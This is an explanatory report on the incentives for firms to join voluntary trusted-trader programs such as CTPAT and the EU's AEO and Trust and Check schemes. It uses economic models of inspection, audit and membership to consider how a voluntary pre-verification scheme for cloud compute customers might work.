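# Incentives to join voluntary trusted programs, from customs to cloud computing

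## What are trusted programs, and what would pre-verification of cloud customers be?

A trusted program is a voluntary scheme in which a firm accepts vetting and security duties, and an authority or a supplier gives it easier treatment in return. Customs agencies run the best-developed examples. In the United States, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) lets importers, carriers, brokers and other trading firms submit their security practices to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) for review. Firms that pass can expect fewer inspections and faster processing. Most other customs administrations run similar programs and call qualifying firms Authorized Economic Operators (AEOs). *Integration of MSMEs into Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programmes*, from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), defines an AEO as a business that customs has certified as meeting set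 standards of security, compliance and reliability.

Researchers have since proposed vetting companies that rent large amounts of computing power, or compute, to build AI systems. Pre-verification would mean checking a customer's identity, ownership and intended use before it asks for a large amount of compute. Most published proposals would make these checks compulsory. A voluntary program would need to offer customers something in return, as CTPAT does, and customs programs provide the longest available record of how such offers work out.

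### The basic exchange

US ports took in the equivalent of 25.5 million twenty-foot containers in 2024, according to gCaptain, a shipping news site. CBP has long said that it cannot physically inspect every arriving container without disrupting trade. *Cargo Container Inspections*, an early review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, records this position. CBP therefore sorts shipments by risk and looks closely at some of them.

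Vetting firms reduces the work of sorting, because one investigation of an importer can inform decisions about thousands of its shipments. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that CTPAT had almost 11,000 members in August 2025 and 157 staff in July 2025, on a budget of $40.5 million a year, or about $3,700 per member. Those members brought in more than 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023. Examining their imports less closely would free CBP officers to inspect the rest, but this is safe only if vetted firms are low-risk and stay that way between visits.

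The firm, by contrast, weighs the reward of membership against the compliance cost, which is whatever it spends to qualify and stay qualified. The reward is the difference between a member's treatment and ordinary treatment, meaning the inspections, waits, limits and licensing the firm would face as a non-member. An importer whose containers CBP rarely opens therefore has little to gain, even if the program's benefits look generous.

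### One container, with and without membership

GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) describes the path that a container of furniture bound from Asia to Long Beach would follow. At least 24 hours before the ship loads the container, the importer and the carrier must send CBP electronic data about the cargo. CBP's risk-scoring software, the Automated Targeting System, then runs the shipment through a set of rules. Each rule has a weight, as GAO explained in 2012, and CBP classes the resulting score as low, medium or high risk. Officers generally have to review the data for medium- and high-risk shipments.

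CBP can act on a worrying score before the ship sails. As of September 2024, it had staff at 61 foreign ports. They can ask local officials to scan a container for radiation or take an image of its contents. If the scan raises concerns, they ask the host government to open the container. If the government declines, CBP can order the carrier not to load the container, or flag it for examination on arrival.

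At Long Beach, the container passes through a radiation scan, which CBP policy requires for all containerized cargo. If it isn't flagged, it can then leave. A flagged container may get a secondary inspection, which typically starts with an x-ray. If officers see an anomaly, the container may go to an examination station, where they unload it and search the contents. They seize any contraband, and release the cargo if they find none. An importer cannot easily predict how often its containers will be inspected this way. CBP aims to inspect all high-risk containers, but GAO found in 2025 that the agency had not clearly defined that term.

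Now suppose the importer belongs to CTPAT. Long before the furniture shipped, it sent CBP evidence that it met the program's minimum security criteria, which cover areas such as container seals, employee screening and cybersecurity. CBP also checked the importer's history of customs violations, then accepted it into Tier 1, with conditional access to benefits. Within a year, CBP specialists were due to visit the importer and at least one of its foreign partners, and a successful visit moved it to Tier 2. Firms that exceed the criteria reach Tier 3. CBP reviews each member's eligibility annually and must revalidate its security every four years. With today's membership, CBP would need to do about 2,750 revalidations a year, or 17 to 18 for each program employee, including those at headquarters.

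A CTPAT importer's container still needs its advance data and still goes through the radiation scan. But CBP may lower the container's risk score as the importer's tier rises, and a lower score generally makes an examination less likely. Officers can still select the container for inspection. If they do, it goes ahead of non-members' shipments in the queue, according to Thomson Reuters, which sells compliance software.

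### How the model spread

According to the ICC, programs of this kind grew out of the September 11 attacks. CBP's predecessor agency started CTPAT in November 2001, and Congress wrote it into law in 2006. In June 2005, the World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body for customs administrations, adopted its SAFE Framework, a set of common standards for securing and easing trade. The WCO added its AEO program in 2007. National agencies could then base their own schemes on a shared template.

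The World Trade Organization later made the idea a treaty obligation. Ministers adopted the WTO's *Agreement on Trade Facilitation* (2013) in Bali, and it took effect on 22 February 2017, once two-thirds of the WTO's 164 members had accepted it, according to the TFA Facility's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*. Article 7.7, reproduced in the TFA Database's *Measure 7.7*, requires each country to give qualifying traders at least three of seven listed benefits. One is a smaller customs guarantee, which is the bond or other security a trader posts to cover duties it may owe. A smaller guarantee leaves the trader with more cash or credit.

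CTPAT was originally meant to secure supply chains, but the article makes security only one of the criteria a country may use, alongside a record of legal compliance, good record-keeping and financial solvency. A government can therefore run a trusted program that is mostly about paying duties correctly. The article also lets a country offer the easier procedures to every trader instead of running a separate scheme. That may be good trade policy, but it removes the incentive to join a program, because a program can attract members only if it treats them better than other traders.

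### Know-your-customer checks and export licenses

Proposals for compute take more of their terms from banking and export control than from customs. A supplier uses know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who its customers are and who owns them. Banks developed these checks to counter money laundering and terrorist financing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds the customer's intent to what a supplier should verify before granting access.

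*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists information a compute customer might have to provide, including proof of incorporation, the names of directors, identity details for the people who ultimately own or control the company, and a broad description of what the compute is for. The ownership details matter because a company restricted by the US government can order compute through a shell company that isn't restricted.

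Banks don't reward customers for passing know-your-customer (KYC) checks, because every customer has to pass them. Pre-verification would involve much the same questions, but cloud customers could decline to answer them.

An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licenses, including those for advanced AI chips. A license exception lets an exporter ship a controlled item without an individual license if the sale meets set conditions. These rules mainly cover shipments of physical chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that as of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud. However, American providers may need a license if they know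 that the AI training they support will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for certain countries. Otherwise, a foreign company that could not buy a chip without a license could often rent time on the same chip without one.

### One request for a large cluster

A young AI company that wants 10,000 AI chips for 90 days to train a model would begin by opening an account with a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, found that providers at this point already collect information such as names, billing addresses, card details and the internet addresses users connect from. Customers can fake much of this, but that hardly matters for a small account.

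Next, the customer requests a higher quota, because providers commonly cap the number of chips a new account can use. For an order this large, the two sides would normally negotiate a contract as well. The provider checks whether the hardware is available, whether the customer can pay and whether the request looks like fraud. If it approves the request, it provisions the hardware, which means assigning the machines, linking them with fast networking and giving the customer access.

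A provider can roughly estimate from an order how much computation it involves. Avellar and Grunewald multiply each chip's peak operations per second by the share of that peak actually in use, the seconds of use, and the number of chips. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40 percent of their peak for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Egan and Heim would set a threshold in operations, high enough to catch only the developers of the most powerful models, and have providers complete KYC before a customer crosses it. They would also have providers watch for accounts that approach the threshold through a series of smaller purchases.

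Under that scheme, our company would face its identity check at about the quota stage, when its engineers are waiting to start a training run. Pre-verification would move the check earlier, to the period between opening the account and making the first large request. The company would submit its ownership documents and a statement of intended use while it had no urgent work waiting. When it later asked for 10,000 chips, the provider would need to examine only what was new, such as the size of the order or a change of purpose, and could promise a quicker answer.

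Unlike CBP, which can open a container, a cloud provider cannot ordinarily inspect its customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably detect large-scale training from the hardware ordered and how it is used, but could not currently verify details such as the type of training data without seeing confidential material. Providers therefore have to rely more on knowing who the customer is. They can, however, cut off access at any time, while CBP loses control of a container once it releases it. But goods entering the country legally must go through CBP, whereas a compute customer who dislikes one provider's questions can try another or split its work among several.

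### Who would join?

The company in this example is a cloud customer, one of three kinds of firm that a compute program might try to enroll. It wants capacity soon and at a tolerable price. It would rather not disclose its investors and plans, and how much it minds will depend on its outside option, meaning what it can get without joining. Some leading AI developers would not be candidates, because they run their own data centers and so have no outside provider to satisfy.

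A cloud provider is in a more awkward position because it would check customers and might also be checked itself. Each additional question it asks takes staff time and may send the customer to a competitor that asks fewer. The provider is the one that grants faster quota approval, so its own reward would have to come from elsewhere, most plausibly from a government.

An overseas data center that buys chips ordinarily faces export licensing, which can bring delay and uncertainty, so a government has something substantial to offer it. The United States already has such a program, called validated end user. The government vets a foreign recipient in advance, and exporters can then ship listed items to it without individual licenses. Avellar and Grunewald note that data centers with this status must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Of the existing arrangements for compute, this one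 looks most like CTPAT. The roles can also overlap, since an overseas company that buys American chips and rents them out is a chip buyer to BIS and a provider to its own customers.

All three kinds of firm would decide for themselves whether to join, and this self-selection is the main difficulty. A well-run company with a clean record can expect to pass vetting easily and enjoy the reward for years. A risky actor, meaning a firm more likely than average to cause the harm the program exists to prevent, has reason to stay out or to join under a false description. Customs can tolerate some of this, because an importer that stays out of CTPAT still has every shipment scored and may have its containers opened. A compute customer that declined pre-verification might face much less scrutiny. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, US cloud providers had no duty to verify customers' identities before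 granting access to advanced AI compute, and the rule the Commerce Department proposed the following year would have covered only foreign customers. A program could therefore fill up with reputable firms and save everyone some time, yet give the authority no information about the customers it was worried about. Can rewards attract the firms an authority most needs to know about?

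## What do traders get for joining?

Customs programs offer fewer inspections, shorter waits, simpler paperwork and smaller financial guarantees. Each benefit has its own conditions, and few members qualify for all four. CTPAT mainly reduces inspections and waiting time. The European Union's AEO program also reduces paperwork and the money that traders tie up at the border, so it better shows how large the rewards can be.

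### Inspections

An inspection delays a container, and the importer may also have to pay for moving, unloading and storing it. Importers can't predict which containers customs will inspect, so a firm that needs goods by a certain date has to allow for the delay on every shipment by ordering earlier or holding more stock. A lower chance of inspection can therefore save money even on containers that customs would not have inspected.

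A reduced number of examinations is near the top of CBP's (2014) list of CTPAT benefits. GAO mentions no fixed reduction in a member's risk score for each tier, so a firm deciding whether to join would find it hard to quantify this benefit. Members may also be exempt from "stratified exams", a separate category of examination, but only if they are in Tier 2 or Tier 3, according to the law firm Harris Sliwoski's *The U.S. Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) Program*.

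The EU makes a firmer promise. Its new customs code, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), entitles AEOs to "more facilitation measures than other economic operators" in customs controls, though it leaves the European Commission to decide what those measures will be. Officials must also count AEO status in a firm's favor when they assess risk.

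Some of these benefits carry over to other countries. GAO lists reciprocal treatment abroad among CTPAT's benefits. The EU can extend the benefits of its AEO safety and security authorization to foreign firms if it recognizes their home program as equivalent and the other country does the same for EU firms. A foreign member might then get lighter security checks at an EU port, but recognition would not give it simpler declarations or a smaller guarantee.

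### Waiting time

Members' containers go to the front of the inspection queue, however long other containers have been waiting, according to *C-TPAT Benefits* (2015) by ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals. The benefit applies, as far as practicable, to "full" CTPAT containers, which presumably excludes those that members share with non-members.

Moving to the front of the examination queue can be worth a lot at a busy port. Suppose an examination station clears 20 containers a day and has 100 waiting. A new arrival would wait about five days, but a member's container could be examined the same day. The station still does the same number of examinations, so everyone else waits slightly longer. Priority is worth less when more of the queue has it, and CTPAT members already account for over half of US imports by value.

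At land borders, members can use Free and Secure Trade (FAST) lanes, dedicated lanes for trucks crossing from Canada or Mexico. Harris Sliwoski notes that CBP gives this access only to highway carriers, so an importer has to hire a member carrier to benefit. GAO describes a similar arrangement at seaports, Advance Qualified Unlading Approval (AQUA) lanes, which speed up the unloading of ships. The direct saving probably goes to the shipping line, because a ship waiting at a berth costs its operator money.

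Members also get priority after a disruption. Harris Sliwoski reports that if CBP has to stop or slow cargo processing, it gives CTPAT members priority when business resumes. Similarly, the new EU code requires the new EU Customs Authority to develop a plan for events such as border closures and natural disasters. Under that plan, national customs offices can speed up AEOs' priority cargo "to the extent possible". Like insurance, this benefit is one that members won't need in most years. A manufacturer that would have to shut a production line if one imported part didn't arrive should value it more than a retailer with a full warehouse.

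### Penalties and advice

CBP may reduce some penalties for members, but this benefit is narrow. Harris Sliwoski describes it as applying to sea carriers that submit advance security data late, so a member importer shouldn't expect leniency for underpaying duty, for example.

CBP also assigns each member a supply chain security specialist. According to GAO, these specialists know about border operations and regional trade threats, so a member with a held shipment or a new route has someone to ask. But the same specialists vet applicants, validate members' security and review incidents, and those reviews can lead CBP to suspend a member, so a firm might hesitate to tell its specialist about a problem. Each specialist's time is also limited, since CTPAT has about 70 members for every employee, including headquarters staff.

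Harris Sliwoski also lists priority at CBP's Centers of Excellence and Expertise, which handle imports by industry, and eligibility for other programs, including one for trade compliance.

### Declarations and deferred payment

The EU has two AEO authorizations, and a firm can hold either or both. The safety and security authorization gives a firm easier security controls. The customs simplifications authorization mostly saves clerical work.

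Only an AEO with the second authorization can apply for centralized clearance, which lets it file declarations with the customs office where it is based, even if the goods arrive somewhere else. A German importer receiving goods in Rotterdam and Antwerp could then deal with its own local office. Such a firm can also ask to record goods in its own electronic system instead of filing a separate declaration each time. For AEOs, customs may also waive the need to present the goods, and then treats them as released as soon as the firm records them. To grant the waiver, customs must already know the nature and flow of the goods, and it can still ask for them to be presented.

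Traders don't need AEO status to use ordinary simplified declarations, which let them provide some data or documents later. But applying to use these declarations is easier for an AEO, because customs may not re-examine criteria it already checked when it granted the status.

Under the new code, a customs representative, such as a broker, needs either this authorization or the newer Trust and Check status to offer its services in an EU country other than its own. A broker with clients in several countries could value this access more than any time saved.

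The WTO agreement lists deferred payment among its seven benefits for trusted traders. It is useful to AEOs in the EU, but it adds nothing to the reward for joining because any trader that posts a guarantee can defer duty for 30 days. A trader can also combine up to 31 days of duty into one total. Payment for a 31-day period is due 15 days after it ends, which gives the trader roughly 30 days of credit on average.

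### Which programs reduce customs guarantees?

A trader in the EU can provide a customs guarantee by depositing money or by finding a guarantor, such as a bank or insurer. A deposit takes cash out of the business, and customs need not pay interest on it. A bank will usually charge a fee for its guarantee and may lend the firm less.

The rules depend on whether the trader already owes the duty. A potential debt is duty that may fall due later, such as duty on foreign goods in a customs warehouse. An existing debt is duty that has already fallen due, even if customs has deferred payment.

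If a trader keeps goods in a customs warehouse with €2 million in potential duty, a comprehensive guarantee, which covers many shipments at once, would ordinarily have to cover the full amount. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/2447* (2015) sets reduced levels of 50 and 30 percent for traders that meet certain conditions, and customs can also waive the guarantee for potential debts.

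| Level | Guarantee the trader posts | Capital freed |
|---|---|---|
| Full amount | €2,000,000 | None |
| 50 percent | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| 30 percent | €600,000 | €1,400,000 |
| Waiver | €0 | €2,000,000 |

How much this is worth depends on how the trader was providing the guarantee. If it had deposited cash and borrows at 6 percent a year, a cut to 30 percent would save it €84,000 annually. If it had paid a bank 1 percent a year for a guarantee, the same cut would save €14,000, plus whatever it gained from extra room to borrow. (Both rates are illustrative.)

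But a trader doesn't need AEO status to get these reductions for potential debts. The European Union's 2013 customs code requires a clean record, good control of operations and records, and sound finances, and the new code keeps that approach. An AEO has already shown all of this, so its application should be easier, but a non-member that meets these criteria could still get the same €1.4 million saving.

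AEO status matters more for existing debts. Under the new code, only an AEO with the customs simplifications authorization or a Trust and Check trader can get a reduced guarantee for these debts, and customs cannot waive the guarantee entirely. If our trader owed €2 million in deferred duty and customs set its guarantee at 30 percent, it would have €1.4 million less tied up than a non-member. The Commission can temporarily ban reduced guarantees and waivers for warehousing and other special procedures, so some reductions may not last.

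CTPAT does not appear to reduce customs bonds, since GAO's list of its benefits doesn't include smaller bonds. This makes sense because none of the 12 areas of security criteria GAO lists covers whether a member can pay its debts, and good security is little evidence that a member will pay its duty. The WTO agreement allows smaller guarantees but doesn't require them, because a country has to offer only three of the seven benefits. Traders therefore have to check each program's rules.

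### How rewards rise with tier

Apart from the exemption from stratified exams at Tier 2, CTPAT members that move up the tiers mostly gain a lower chance of inspection. That may not be enough to persuade a firm to exceed the minimum criteria if CBP already inspects few of its shipments.

Tiers let CBP give firms some benefits quickly and hold back the rest until it has seen their security for itself. The drawback is that Tier 1 members can receive easier treatment based only on documents and a background check.

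Neither of the EU's two AEO authorizations ranks above the other. A firm chooses according to whether it wants easier security controls, easier paperwork or both. The EU has now added a status with more demanding requirements and greater benefits than either authorization.

### Trust and Check traders

The EU adopted its new customs code, *Regulation (EU) 2026/2108* (2026), on 16 September 2026 and published it three days later. The Brussels Times reported in *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026) that the code has entered into force. However, most of it, including the rules for granting Trust and Check status, does not apply until September 2027, so no trader can hold that status yet.

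The main new benefit is that traders could release their own goods. At present a customs office normally decides when goods may enter the market. A Trust and Check trader could receive a container at its own warehouse and release the contents on behalf of customs, provided it sent real-time information about their arrival. Customs could also authorize the trader to do some checks itself. If the trader suspected the goods broke product rules, it would have to tell customs immediately and wait for a decision. Customs could still demand to see the goods.

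Depending on their business, these traders could also supply some data after release and move certain goods under customs supervision without a separate transit procedure. They could calculate their own duty for up to 31 days of shipments and send customs one total within five days of the end of the period. Their credit period would be no longer than other traders can already get, so this benefit is mostly administrative.

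In return, a trader would have to give customs access to its systems and data, including its accounting system, its commercial and transport records, and the systems that track its goods, as close to real time as technically possible. Applicants need at least two years of regular customs activity, and customs must look at three years of their data. Officials would then visit at least every two years, compared with every three for an AEO. The trader would also have to report changes in its ownership, finances or business model.

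This looks to me like a better exchange than CTPAT's for both sides, at least on paper. The trader gets a large and visible reward, and the authority gets a continuous record instead of CTPAT's visit every four years. But a dishonest trader that can release its own goods could do more damage. Goods released in one EU country can circulate in all of them, so a lax national office could put the others at risk. The code therefore lets the EU Customs Authority verify a trader's compliance, and the Commission can require a country to suspend or revoke the status.

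Self-release and periodic duty calculation apply from 1 July 2028, but most importers must keep filing customs declarations until the end of February 2031, so they may not get the full benefit before then. Authorizations for centralized clearance and entry in a trader's own records expire on 1 March 2034. AEO status will continue but lose some of its most distinctive benefits, which should push larger traders toward Trust and Check.

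### What each benefit saves, and what it costs the authority

Some rewards are nearly free for the authority to give, while others take up staff time or put revenue at risk.

| Benefit | What it mainly saves the trader | What it costs the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer examinations | Time and uncertainty | Fewer chances to catch a bad shipment, though it frees inspectors |
| Front-of-the-line inspection | Time | Almost nothing, since other traders bear the delay |
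| Dedicated lanes | Time | Lane space and officers |
| Priority after a disruption | Uncertainty | Little beyond planning |
| Reduced penalties | Money | Some revenue and deterrence |
| Simplified declarations and centralized clearance | Staff time | Less information at release, or more coordination between offices |
| Deferred payment | Money | Later revenue |
| Reduced guarantee | Money | Security for revenue |
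| Assigned specialist | Uncertainty | Staff time |
| Certified status | Effort spent proving reliability to partners | Nothing beyond the vetting |

The reduced guarantee is the clearest example of a benefit to traders that can create risk for the authority. If the trader in the example went bankrupt owing the full €2 million, a 30 percent guarantee would cover €600,000. Customs would have to pursue the remaining €1.4 million, the amount the reduction had freed for the trader. The EU therefore asks about solvency before it reduces a guarantee. It has no similar reason to consider a firm's finances when it moves a container up the queue.

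Unlike the other benefits, certified status gets its value from business partners. ICPA lists winning new customers and keeping existing ones that require certification among the reasons to join CTPAT. A buyer can't easily inspect every supplier's warehouse, so it may rely on CBP having done so. Certification is a useful signal only while CBP turns away or removes firms with poor security, so careless vetting would make membership less valuable to good members. Certified status can also attract firms that the other benefits don't. An exporter or trucking company that is rarely inspected would gain little from a lower risk score, but it may still join if its largest customer insists.

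## When is it worth a firm's while to join?

For an importer whose main reward is fewer inspections, whether joining pays depends on how much less often customs would open its containers, what each inspection costs, and how many containers it brings in.

Suppose customs inspects 6 percent of non-members' containers and 2 percent of members', and each inspection costs the importer $2,500 in fees and delay. Membership then saves 4 percent of $2,500, or $100, on the average container. If the importer spends $66,000 a year on compliance, close to the average in a survey of CTPAT importers, it breaks even at 660 containers a year. With 2,000 containers it would gain $134,000, and with 200 it would lose $46,000.

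*Securing the Containerized Supply Chain* (Bakshi and Gans, 2010) puts the inspection rate for non-members at 5 to 6 percent. The example assumes the 2 percent and the $2,500, and it treats the compliance cost as the same for every importer. Some costs, such as container seals, rise with volume, but a fence costs about the same however many containers an importer handles, so membership favors large importers.

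### The reward is a difference

The break-even point moves with the gap between members' and outsiders' treatment.

| Change to the example | Saving per container | Break-even (containers a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | 660 |
| Customs halves both inspection rates | $50 | 1,320 |
| Faster scanners cut the cost of any inspection to $500 | $20 | 3,300 |
| Members go to the front of the queue, which cuts their cost per inspection to $1,500 | $120 | 550 |
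| Customs inspects 10 percent of non-members' containers | $200 | 330 |

Halving the inspection rates or buying faster scanners leaves every importer better off, members included, but fewer of them have a reason to join. Customs can also make membership more attractive by treating outsiders worse, as in the last row. (The same subtraction applies to compute: a cloud provider that approved every large request within a day would have little speed left to offer verified customers.)

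### The joining condition

The example takes the inspection rates as given. Bakshi and Gans asked how an agency would choose them if it knew that firms and attackers would respond. Their model of CTPAT is a game in which the players move in order:

1. CBP decides how often to inspect containers at each level of risk and how thoroughly. It also decides how often to audit members and how heavily to penalize those that neglect their security duties.
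2. Each firm decides whether to join.
3. Terrorists, who can attempt one attack in the year, pick the container that gives them the best chance of success.

A member pays its compliance cost and waits when CBP inspects its containers. A non-member pays only for waiting, but waits more often. A firm therefore joins if

*c* ≤ (*p*<sub>n</sub> − *p*<sub>m</sub>) × *w* × *T*

Here *c* is the firm's compliance cost per dollar of goods, including its audit costs. The inspection rates for non-members and members are *p*<sub>n</sub> and *p*<sub>m</sub>. The cost of an hour's wait per dollar of goods is *w*, and *T* is the expected number of hours a container spends in inspection, including time in the queue.

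Bakshi and Gans assume that *w* is the same for every firm, because waiting mainly ties up capital in proportion to the value of the goods. Firms then differ only in their compliance costs, and the firms that join are those with costs below a single cutoff.

The cutoff depends partly on how many firms join. Members' containers enter the inspection queue less often, so each new member shortens the wait for everyone, including non-members, and slightly reduces the next firm's benefit from joining. Bakshi and Gans proved that any given set of inspection rules leads to exactly one cutoff.

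The value of *w* is much less certain. In a numerical example, Bakshi and Gans derived it from a 20 percent annual cost of capital, which makes a day's delay to a $70,000 container cost about $35. But they also cite an estimate that unexpected delays cost around 0.5 percent of a container's value per day, or $350. The $2,500 inspection in the break-even example is equivalent to about a week's delay at $350 a day, or ten weeks at $35. The lower figure may suit a retailer that holds plenty of stock, but it seems far too low for a factory waiting for a part.

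In the model, members and non-members also wait in the same first-come, first-served queue. CTPAT puts members at the front, so on this point the condition understates the reward for joining.

### How attackers affect the inspection rates

In the model, a container's risk score is the chance that a weapon hidden inside would get past every check up to and including the routine radiation scan. CBP can then inspect the container more closely but may still miss a weapon.

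CBP doesn't have the capacity to inspect everything closely. If it inspected only the very riskiest containers, terrorists would use slightly less risky ones. So it ignores containers below some cutoff score and inspects the rest just often enough that a weapon has the same chance of getting through in any of them. For a container with score *x* above the cutoff *x*<sub>0</sub>, and a chance *e* that a close inspection misses the weapon, the inspection rate is

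*p*(*x*) = (1 − *x*<sub>0</sub>/*x*) / (1 − *e*)

In one of the paper's numerical cases, *x*<sub>0</sub> and *e* are both about 0.4. CBP would inspect a container with a score of 0.5 about a third of the time and one with a score of 0.8 about 83 percent of the time. A weapon in either container would have a 40 percent chance of getting through. Bakshi and Gans warn that the inputs are hard to estimate, so this isn't a forecast. Members have taken security measures, so their containers have lower scores on average and CBP inspects fewer of them.

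This reasoning suits a terrorist group with one weapon, which would look for the weakest container. It suits drug smuggling less well, because a smuggler can send many shipments and accept losing some, and so has less reason to search for the weakest container. GAO found that drug smuggling made up just under half of the security incidents involving CTPAT members in fiscal years 2020 through 2024.

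### How often must the agency audit members?

Without audits, a firm could join, get fewer inspections and skip the security work. In Bakshi and Gans's model, every member with a positive compliance cost would do this. CBP would be worse off than if such a firm had never joined, because it would inspect the firm's containers less even though they were no safer.

To see how many audits would stop it, take the importer at the break-even point, which spends $66,000 a year on compliance and saves $66,000 on inspections. If it stops doing the security work, it keeps the first $66,000. If CBP audits it, however, it loses the year's saving and pays a penalty of up to *g* times that saving. With an audit probability of *q*, its expected loss is *q* × (1 + *g*) × $66,000. Shirking stops paying when this reaches $66,000, so the lowest audit rate that works is

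*q* = 1 / (1 + *g*)

To deter shirking, CBP has to audit half its members each year if the largest possible penalty equals the benefit, a quarter if the penalty can be three times the benefit, and a tenth if it can be nine times. The paper counts what the firm pays for an audit as part of the penalty. Members with lower compliance costs gain less from shirking, so the same audit rate deters them too. Audits cost members money and so discourage firms from joining, so CBP's best policy in the model is to set the penalty as high as it can and audit less.

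In practice, CBP audits fewer than half of members each year. When Bakshi and Gans wrote, it planned to revalidate members every three years, and the law now requires it to do so at least once every four. In 2024, CBP carried out over 2,400 validations in a program with more than 10,000 members, according to a consultancy's summary of CBP's figures, CT Strategies' *CTPAT 2024 Impact Report*. In the model, a rate of about one in four would deter shirking only if the penalty were at least three times the annual benefit.

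CTPAT's penalties are probably not that large. Under the federal statute, CBP can deny benefits to a member that fails to meet the requirements. If the firm gets its benefits back as soon as it fixes the problem, *g* is close to zero and, by the formula, CBP would have to audit every member every year. If the firm instead lost its benefits for three more years, *g* would be about three.

The model also assumes that an audit always detects shirking and that CBP always punishes it. GAO describes a member that faced no enforcement action after an incident in 2021 and was involved in dozens more before CBP suspended it two years later. CTPAT guidance requires an analysis after every incident involving a member, but CBP completed only 35 in five years, covering less than 2 percent of those incidents, according to *CTPAT enforcement needs improvement report finds*, by the trade law firm Sandler,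 Travis & Rosenberg. A penalty that CBP rarely imposes deters shirking much less than its nominal size suggests.

The formula counts only the inspection benefit. If CBP expelled a supplier whose largest customer requires certification, the supplier could lose that customer, and that risk might deter it more than any fine. Bakshi and Gans acknowledge that leaving out other benefits may have made their audit rate too high.

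### Why more inspection capacity lowers membership

Bakshi and Gans find that fewer firms join when CBP has more inspectors and better equipment, a result they describe as surprising. The table shows four of the capacity levels in their numerical example. The hours saved follow from their cutoff compliance cost and their value for *w*.

| Inspection capacity (index) | Non-members' containers inspected | Members' containers inspected | Average wait in the queue | Average delay saved per container by joining | Share of containers from members |
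|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 220 hours | 5.6 hours | 32% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 2.7% | 47 hours | 4.7 hours | 17% |
| 100 | 52.5% | 32.3% | 11 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.4% |
| 500 | 97.5% | 95.7% | 6 hours | 0.1 hours | Almost none |

A non-member's average delay, counting the containers that CBP doesn't inspect, is about six hours in every row. Bakshi and Gans assume that firms will tolerate up to six hours before they stop shipping by sea, and that CBP, whose only aim in the model is to prevent a disaster, always inspects up to that limit. Extra capacity therefore lets CBP inspect more containers, and inspect them better, but doesn't shorten non-members' delays.

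More inspection capacity hurts members. When capacity is scarce, CBP inspects only the riskiest containers, and few of those belong to members. As capacity grows, it also inspects less risky containers, including members' containers. In the last row, it inspects almost everything, so membership saves about six minutes per container.

Membership falls, but so does the expected loss from an attempted attack, from $324 billion in the first row to about $40 billion in the last, because CBP no longer needs firms to do the security work. The drawback is that CBP has to pay for the capacity, whereas members pay for their own security.

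The assumption that CBP inspects up to the limit of what trade can bear is hard to accept, because CBP has to keep goods moving as well as keep weapons out. Bakshi and Gans left for future work a version that counts firms' delays among CBP's costs. But a more lenient agency could still produce the same result. If CBP used new capacity to shorten queues, *T* would fall and the reward would shrink with it, as with the faster scanners in the break-even example. CBP could offset this by widening the gap between the two inspection rates.

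The direction of the result therefore seems more reliable than the membership figures, which depend heavily on the cost of delay. If delay costs $35 a day, the 5.6 hours saved in the first row are worth about $8 on a $70,000 container. The average compliance cost in the example is $10 per container, so most firms stay out. At $350 a day, the saving would be worth about $82, and nearly every firm would want to join.

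### Strategic delay

If the reward for joining is the difference between how an agency treats members and outsiders, the agency can increase it by treating outsiders worse. Bakshi and Gans call this strategic delay. CBP would inspect some outsiders' containers more often than security requires, to give those firms a stronger reason to join.

In the model, CBP would make extra inspections only of containers whose risk scores are much more common among non-members than members. It would inspect all of these containers, even though terrorists would do better to choose others. The extra inspections waste time, but they lengthen the queue and fall mostly on non-members, which gives firms a reason to join. CBP benefits overall if enough firms do so and secure their supply chains.

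The paper proves that strategic delay could be worthwhile for CBP, but in the numerical tests CBP's best policy involved no excess inspections at any capacity level tried. The result is better read as a warning about an agency's incentives than as a prediction of its behavior.

Strategic delay would also harm most the firms that are too small to join. The importer with 200 containers in the break-even example spends $30,000 a year on inspections at a 6 percent inspection rate. If customs raised the rate for outsiders to 10 percent, the importer would spend $50,000. Joining would still cost $76,000 ($66,000 for compliance and $10,000 for the inspections that members face), so the importer would stay out and pay $20,000 more each year, with no improvement in its security.

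### Which firms should the agency court?

In the Bakshi and Gans model, firms care only about delay. But an importer may also want to keep smugglers out of its containers for its own sake, since an incident could interrupt its supplies or damage its reputation. Nikoofal, Pourakbar and Gümüş (2022), in *Securing Containerized Supply Chain through Public and Private Partnership*, add this to the joining condition. In annual terms, a firm joins if

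*C* ≤ (*p*<sub>n</sub> − *p*<sub>m</sub>) × *N* × *k* × *T* + *d* × *L*

*C* is the yearly compliance cost, *N* the number of containers and *k* the cost of delaying one container by an hour. The new term multiplies *L*, the firm's loss if an attacker succeeds, by *d*, how much joining reduces the chance of that loss. The importer with 200 containers was $46,000 a year short of breaking even. Joining would be worthwhile for it if an incident would cost $5 million and membership cut the yearly chance of one by at least 0.92 percentage points.

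The government in this model ranks firms by how attractive they are to an attacker, which depends on factors such as their container volume and existing security. It makes the top-ranked firm an offer just good enough to accept, which also draws in some other firms. It then repeats the process with the most attractive target still outside the program. Finally, it picks the group of members that gives the lowest total cost from attacks and congestion, rather than trying to enroll everyone.

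Every member gets the security benefit, but the government offers fewer inspections only where that benefit alone isn't enough to make a firm join. Nikoofal and colleagues call reduced inspection a screening tool because it appeals most to firms that lose a lot from delay. The government has reason to limit these reductions, since each inspection a member avoids also shortens the queue for firms outside the program.

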